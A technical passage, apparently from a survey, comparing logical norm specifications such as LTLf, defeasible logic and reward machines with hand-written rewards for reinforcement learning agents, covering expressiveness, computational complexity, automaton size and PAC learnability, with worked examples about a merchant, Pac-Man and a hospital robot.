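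Agents trained with these monitors did at least as well as agents trained with yes-or-no monitors, and in some environments better. They also sometimes beat agents trained on hand-written rewards, a comparison that the restraining-bolt experiments lacked. But a graded signal helps an agent learn even if it isn't a good measure of harm, and taking the minimum has odd consequences. Suppose `far` measures how far the robot stays from people:

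| Trip | Values of `far` | Value of `G far` | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One close pass | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Close all the way | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The formula gives both trips the same value because only the worst moment counts. Similarly, when norms are joined with "and", only the lowest score counts. If the robot scores 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for politeness, becoming more polite doesn't raise the combined score. A person who cares about averages or trade-offs can write them in one line of Python.

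For safety formulas, the method also fixes the reward at zero or a negative constant from the first violation until the episode ends. A car that has run one red light therefore gets the same reward whether or not it runs the next one.

Another problem is that the product the agent learns from, as published, includes the monitor's states but not its registers, although the reward depends on both. After a close pass, the robot's reward can't rise above 0.2, but the agent can't see this in the product. The merchant's hidden variable `due` caused the same problem, and the solution is again to show the agent the stored values.

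*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a different scale, called robustness. A formula such as `distance > 30` has robustness distance − 30, so a car 35 metres behind another scores 5, and one at 28 metres scores −2. A reward machine can change state when a formula's robustness crosses a chosen threshold. Several machines can run side by side, and the total reward is a weighted sum.

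Robustness depends on units. If a car is 5 metres beyond the minimum distance and 3 metres per second below the speed limit, "and" returns the smaller margin, 3, which is for speed. If distance is measured in kilometres, the distance margin becomes 0.005, so "and" returns 0.005 instead. The designer has to choose comparable scales, thresholds and weights, none of which follows from the norms.

### Reasons that change their weight

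Philosophers' deeper objection to a single scale is that some moral categories come in degrees and others don't. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes deontic categories, such as right and wrong, which don't come in degrees, from evaluative ones, such as good and bad, which do. A yes-or-no formula therefore suits a verdict that an action is forbidden, and a reward suits a judgement of how bad it is, but neither can express both.

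A single reward is also not a good model of the reasons behind a verdict. There are usually several reasons for and against an action. Going for a run, for example, is unpleasant but healthy, and a single number hides that there were two considerations. Knoks and Slavkovik see more promise in a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that keeps a separate reward function for each value and ranks the values strictly, but they object that the ranking is the same in every situation. Someone who can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner should save the child, but in another situation, keeping a promise might matter more than a child's welfare. The objection applies equally to the strict ranking in the ordered restraining bolt.

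*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) relaxes the ranking for self-driving cars by leaving some objectives unranked relative to each other. Suppose safety ranks above both comfort and speed, but comfort and speed aren't ranked against each other. The safer of two manoeuvres is then preferred. If they are equally safe, but one is more comfortable and the other is faster, they are incomparable. None of the 17 formalisms can express this, since each has to rank every pair of policies or treat them as equal. However, a partial ranking still doesn't change with the situation.

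Defeasible rules can make that change, provided that an author describes the situations:

```
promise:  promised                      ⇒  must go to dinner
rescue:   child_needs_help              ⇒  must not go to dinner
crisis:   friend_in_danger, minor_need  ⇒  must go to dinner
rescue > promise
crisis > rescue
```

If the child has only lost a toy and the friend is in danger, `crisis` overrides `rescue`. If the child is drowning, `minor_need` is false and `rescue` takes priority. An `if` statement can do the same. In both notations, someone has to foresee the reversal, and `minor_need` still reduces a matter of degree to a yes-or-no question.

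Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that the broken promise still matters, since it explains why an apology is due. A theorem prover's log would show that the `promise` rule was defeated, but a total of penalties would not.

### Weak languages on purpose

Defenders of logical specifications can reply that designers often choose a weak language because its restrictions make analysis possible. For example, *Do It for HER* (2026) starts from a version of LTLf whose propositions can be statements about numbers and objects, then restricts it to a fragment that still compiles into a finite automaton.

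Krug and Neider similarly restrict the conditions on their reward machines' transitions. A condition such as `distance > 30` must be written in a logic where an algorithm can always determine whether a condition can be true. This lets software check that a machine never has two possible next states. If one transition requires `distance > 30` and another `distance < 40`, a solver finds that 35 satisfies both. They criticise a rival design that allows conditions and rewards to be arbitrary functions of the whole history, observing that such powerful functions make the machine itself unnecessary.

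Much of the popularity of Markovian rewards comes from the same trade-off. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that their fit with existing planning and learning algorithms has historically mattered more than how much they can express. Subramani and colleagues likewise suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive of their 17 formalisms in general.

Programmers can restrict code in the same way, though, and in either case the analysis covers only the part of the norm that the restricted language can express.

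## What is undecidable, slow or unlearnable

People who complain that logical rules don't scale may mean any of three things. Some questions about rules have no algorithm that always answers them. Others have one, but it takes too long or needs too much memory. And for some goals, no finite amount of experience is sure to be enough for an agent to learn to achieve them, however fast its computer is.

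### From linear time to no algorithm

The difficulty of reasoning with rules depends on both the language and the question:

| Question | Difficulty | What people can state |
|---|---|---|
| Does a duty follow from a set of propositional defeasible rules? | Linear time | Defaults, exceptions and priorities |
| Does an answer-set program have an answer set? | NP-complete | Choices between alternatives |
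| Does any finite history make an LTLf formula true? | PSPACE-complete | Deadlines and sequences |
| Can an agent make an LTLf formula true whatever its environment does? | 2EXPTIME-complete | The same norms, guaranteed against every response |
| Is a first-order formula true in every possible situation? | Undecidable | "Every" and "some", for any number of things |

Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* proves that reasoning with defeasible rules without variables takes linear time, meaning that twice as many rules take at most about twice as long. The method first rewrites the rules into a simpler form, which also takes linear time and lengthens them by at most a constant factor. Governatori and colleagues later showed that the deontic version used in the normative supervisor also runs in linear time.

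The rule `ghost(G) ⇒ must not eat(G)` has one variable, so with two ghosts it stands for two propositional rules. A rule with three variables, for a doctor, a patient and a visitor, stands for a million (100³) in a hospital with 100 people, and each further variable multiplies this by 100. For a related logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear complexity for propositional theories but exponential complexity for arbitrary ones. According to Maher, the conclusions of full first-order defeasible logic are recursively enumerable. Software can eventually list each of them, but it may run forever on a statement that doesn't follow.

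NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. A care robot that has to visit 30 patients, each in the morning or the afternoon, has 2³⁰ possible schedules, about a billion. An author can leave the choice open in an answer-set program, and the solver looks for a schedule that satisfies the rules, usually without trying most of the others. Weak constraints make the task harder, because the solver also has to show that no other valid schedule has a lower total penalty for violating them.

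PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi proved in 2013 that LTLf satisfiability is among the hardest of these. A fairly short formula can describe a 40-digit binary counter that must count from zero to its maximum, so the shortest history that makes the formula true has about 1.1 trillion steps. Software can search for such a history without storing it, by keeping only the current step and what the formula still requires. Checking whether one finished game broke a norm is much easier, because it only requires going through that game.

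De Giacomo and Vardi showed in 2015 that LTLf synthesis, the search for a strategy that works against every response of the environment, is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means it is one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps for an input of length n. That is 4.3 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Researchers have proved that no fast algorithm exists for 2EXPTIME-complete problems, whereas they only suspect this for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems.

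An author can use first-order logic to require that every patient have a nurse who isn't a relative, however many patients there are. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is true in all possible situations. If the hospital has a fixed list of patients and nurses, software can write out all the cases, which makes the question decidable.

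### Why an automaton can be so much larger than its formula

Software that turns a formula into a reward needs a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each event. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states, and it accepts a history if at least one sequence of choices meets its acceptance condition. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives the worst-case sizes as exponential for nondeterministic automata and doubly exponential for deterministic ones.

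A state of the nondeterministic automaton can record which parts of the formula still have to come true, so a formula with n parts needs up to 2ⁿ states. The deterministic automaton has only one possible next state at each step, so each of its states has to track the whole set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in. There are up to 2^(2ⁿ) such sets.

Suppose a robot at a hospital entrance may admit a visitor only if that visitor has signed in. Badge numbers have n binary digits, and the propositions b1, b2 and so on give the digits of the badge shown at each step. On a day with a single request for entry, this formula is true if the visitor signed in first:

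```
F(sign_in & F request
  & (b1 <-> F(request & b1))
  & (b2 <-> F(request & b2)) & ...)
```

The symbol `<->` means that both sides are true or both are false. Each extra digit adds only one bracket to the formula. But the automaton has to remember exactly which badges have signed in, because the visitor at the door could have any of them:

| Digits | Possible badges | States needed, at least |
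|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Formulas that count back from the end of a history can also produce large automata. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) attributes a doubly exponential blow-up partly to formulas that use X ("next") to identify the k-th last position. If Pac-Man must not eat a ghost exactly ten moves before the game ends, the automaton has to store whether he ate one on each of the last ten moves, because the game could end at any point. This takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

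Most norms require much less memory. For the merchant's deadline, the automaton only has to remember whether a trip is under way. Neufeld and colleagues note that an automaton's size depends mainly on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested, and that automata for most norms remain manageable. Software also translates each formula only once, before training. For LTL over infinite histories, *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) does the translation through automata for finite histories, which software can shrink along the way. This can make synthesis much faster in practice, but the worst case is still doubly exponential.

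### Ten norms at once

Even small automata can make the learning problem large, because the agent learns on the product of the environment and all the automata. Ten norms, each with a three-state automaton, multiply the number of environment states by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A map with 1,000 states becomes a product with 59 million states, and a table of Q-values for five actions needs 295 million entries.

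The merchant's automata stay well below that upper limit. Each has three states, "free", "due" and "violated", but it resets after every breach, so the agent never acts from "violated". Ten such norms therefore produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If all ten duties begin when the merchant leaves home and end at the market, the automata mostly change state together, and the agent meets only a few of these combinations. Software can save time by leaving out combinations that can never occur.

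Neural networks avoid the table. In their 2026 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues gave the network one input for each state of each automaton, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. Ten three-state automata then add 30 inputs instead of multiplying the size of a table by 59,049. The network still has to learn how to behave in different combinations of states, but it can apply what it learns in one combination to others.

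### Measured times

In the 2022 Pac-Man experiments, a query to the theorem prover SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. When every available move broke a norm, finding the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114. That is fast enough for Pac-Man, but a car at 30 metres per second covers 3.4 metres in 114 milliseconds. The researchers described the extra time as substantial and expected it to limit the supervisor in applications that must process a lot of data very quickly. The same checks in ordinary code would probably take microseconds, but the researchers didn't time them.

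Even short queries matter during training. At 1.1 milliseconds each, 20 million steps would add about six hours.

Deriving penalties from a ranking of norms takes much more computation. Neufeld and colleagues' calculation for the merchant's conflicting norms took two and a half hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory, while the study's other calculations fitted on a machine with 16 GB. In the worst case, the number of candidate policies the method has to find is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five actions and 20 states, that is about 95 trillion policies. If a norm's automaton doubles the number of states, the number of policies is squared.

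The 2026 search for Pac-Man's penalties avoids this explosion, but Neufeld and colleagues call their method "still computationally expensive". Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single core, so the longest searches, which trained 500 agents each, used around 2,500 core-hours. That is a thousand times as many as the merchant's calculation, though many of the runs can take place in parallel.

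In another test on the merchant's map, the search found different penalties from the exact method, but the merchant learned the same policy.

### A goal that may need unlimited experience

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by whether it is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Given a margin of error and a confidence level, a PAC algorithm must use a limited number of samples to find, with at least that confidence, a policy within that margin of the best one. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

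*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an agent can learn an LTL objective with this guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Eventually reach the goal" fails this condition, because an agent that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive later.

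The proof uses two environments that are mirror images. In a version with the merchant, the market is behind a gate with two levers. Each time the merchant pulls the correct lever, the gate opens with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Each pull of the wrong lever jams the gate forever with the same probability. A merchant who keeps pulling the correct lever is certain to get in eventually, while one who keeps pulling the wrong lever never does.

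During training, the merchant can pull both levers and start again if the gate jams. A single opening or jam reveals which lever is which. But the chance that nothing at all happens in N pulls is (1 − p)^N, and the merchant then has to guess. To keep the risk of a wrong guess to 10%, the chance of seeing nothing must be at most 20%, so N must be at least

log(0.2) ÷ log(1 − p)

| Probability p | Pulls needed |
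|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

The merchant doesn't know p, and any number of pulls the designer chooses will be too few if p is small enough. Permanent bans have the same problem, because a merchant who must never jam the gate has to find out which lever jams it.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms in the two mirror-image environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

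### Changing the goal

The problem disappears if the goal has a fixed time limit. Suppose the merchant has only 100 pulls to open the gate. If p is one in a million, even the right lever opens it only 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely reduces the chance of success. If p is large enough to matter, the merchant soon sees what the levers do. Using LTLf instead of LTL isn't sufficient, because LTLf histories are finite but can have any length. The episodes also need a known maximum length, and the merchant's episodes have one because they time out.

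Time limits make LTL formulas long. To require that something holds for 100 steps, an author has to join 100 conditions with "and". A Python loop is shorter, and so is the notation in some specification languages that Yang and colleagues point to for this reason.

Discounting is the usual alternative, since it makes the distant future count for almost nothing. But it can change which policy is best. Suppose the merchant can take a shortcut or a safe road. The shortcut reaches the market in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a ravine, while the road always reaches the market in ten steps. An agent that maximises the probability of `F at_market` takes the road. With 1 point for arriving and a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the road 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Raising the factor to 0.99 makes the road better, at 0.90 against 0.495, but if the road takes 100 steps,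 its value falls to 0.37 and the shortcut is better.

A high enough discount factor would give the right answer in any one environment, but how high it must be depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the best policy for reaching a goal in every environment. High discount factors also slow learning. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) write that most algorithms become increasingly unstable as the factor approaches 1.

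An agent can instead maximise its average reward per step. If the merchant earns 1 point for every step after arriving, the safe road has a long-run average of 1, however long it is, and the shortcut has an average of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that reward machines can translate any LTL objective into average rewards so that the best policies for the rewards also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. This requires memory. If a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, a reward without memory gives the same long-run average to a car that never stops there as to one that stops once and drives on.

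But average rewards don't solve the merchant's problem with the levers, and an agent can't learn to maximize them with a PAC guarantee either. The translation replaces the original problem with a better-studied one.

Kazemi and colleagues use average rewards for agents that learn in one uninterrupted run. Their guarantee requires, roughly, that the agent can always get back to where it was, so it doesn't apply to an environment where a gate can jam forever. It also covers only formulas that no finite history can violate, such as "visit the charging station again and again". It doesn't cover a ban on eating ghosts, because eating one ghost violates the ban.

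### Guarantees with more knowledge or more patience

A designer who knows that p is at least 0.001 can have the merchant pull the levers 1,609 times and stop. Several methods rely on such knowledge. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) needs one additional parameter of the environment. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) needs the minimum transition probability and limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy over the course of learning.

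Without this knowledge, an algorithm can still succeed in the limit. The 2024 work on average rewards proved that an agent can learn any LTL objective in the limit, but the proof doesn't show how long this takes. Palasamudram and colleagues avoid rewards and guess the missing probability in stages. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it allows an error and a failure rate of 1/2ᵏ each. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 on, because 1/2¹⁰ is just under 0.001. From then on, the chance of any failure is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + …, or about 0.2%. Once the allowed error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, each successful stage produces an optimal policy.

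The algorithm found optimal policies quickly in the benchmark tests. But when the guarantee takes effect depends on the same unknown probabilities, so nobody can tell from the algorithm's progress whether it has taken effect yet. A guarantee in the limit is therefore of little use to a designer who has to decide now whether a robot is ready.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, compare how much experience different objectives require. They assume a simulator in which the algorithm can try any action in any state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples per state and action is:

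| Objective | Samples |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Average reward | (H + B) / ε² |
| Reach a goal | B / ε² |
| Visit a place again and again forever | 1/p + B / ε² |

Here ε is the margin of error, and B is an upper limit on the average time the agent takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. H is an upper limit on how much the rewards before that point can vary, and p is a lower limit on certain transition probabilities. Wagner and colleagues prove that the 1/p term is unavoidable for the last objective.

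For levers with p = 0.001, B is 1,000, because the gate takes 1,000 pulls on average to open or jam. With ε = 0.1, the formula for reaching a goal gives 100,000 samples, the same as for a discounted reward with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward needs 100 million. So goals in temporal logic don't always require more experience than discounted rewards. The designer chooses γ but not B, which depends on the environment.

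### Costs that hand-written rewards share

The theorem about LTL applies to a goal whatever notation expresses it. If a programmer gives the merchant 1 point for reaching the market and doesn't discount it, the merchant faces the same two levers with no more information than before. Discounting or a fixed time limit exempts ordinary reward functions from the theorem, and also exempts penalties compiled from violation formulas. Average rewards don't provide this exemption.

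Writing the specification as code doesn't make penalties easier to derive. Neufeld and colleagues took their method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who wrote the ethical reward functions by hand and then used the same computationally demanding algorithm to find the weights. The sampling search for Pac-Man's penalties would take just as much computation if a Python function detected the violations.

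Memory is more complicated. The robot at the hospital entrance needs only a few lines of Python:

```
if sign_in:
    signed_in.add(badge)
if admits_visitor and badge not in signed_in:
    points -= r
```

This program stores only the badges it has seen, so it doesn't have to list four billion states. But if the agent receives the whole set as part of its state, a table of Q-values needs separate entries for every set that occurs. The programmer can avoid this by giving the agent one input that is true if the current visitor has signed in, which is enough to decide whether to open the door. Someone writing logical rules can do the same by adding a proposition `has_signed_in` and writing `F(admit & !has_signed_in)`, which needs only two states. In both cases, ordinary code keeps the list of badges.

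Logical specifications, unlike code, require translating formulas into automata or running a theorem prover. But it is harder to check whether a revision to code has changed its behavior. An algorithm can always determine whether two LTLf formulas are true of the same histories, though this may take exponential time in the worst case. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always determine whether two reward functions written in an unrestricted programming language return the same rewards.
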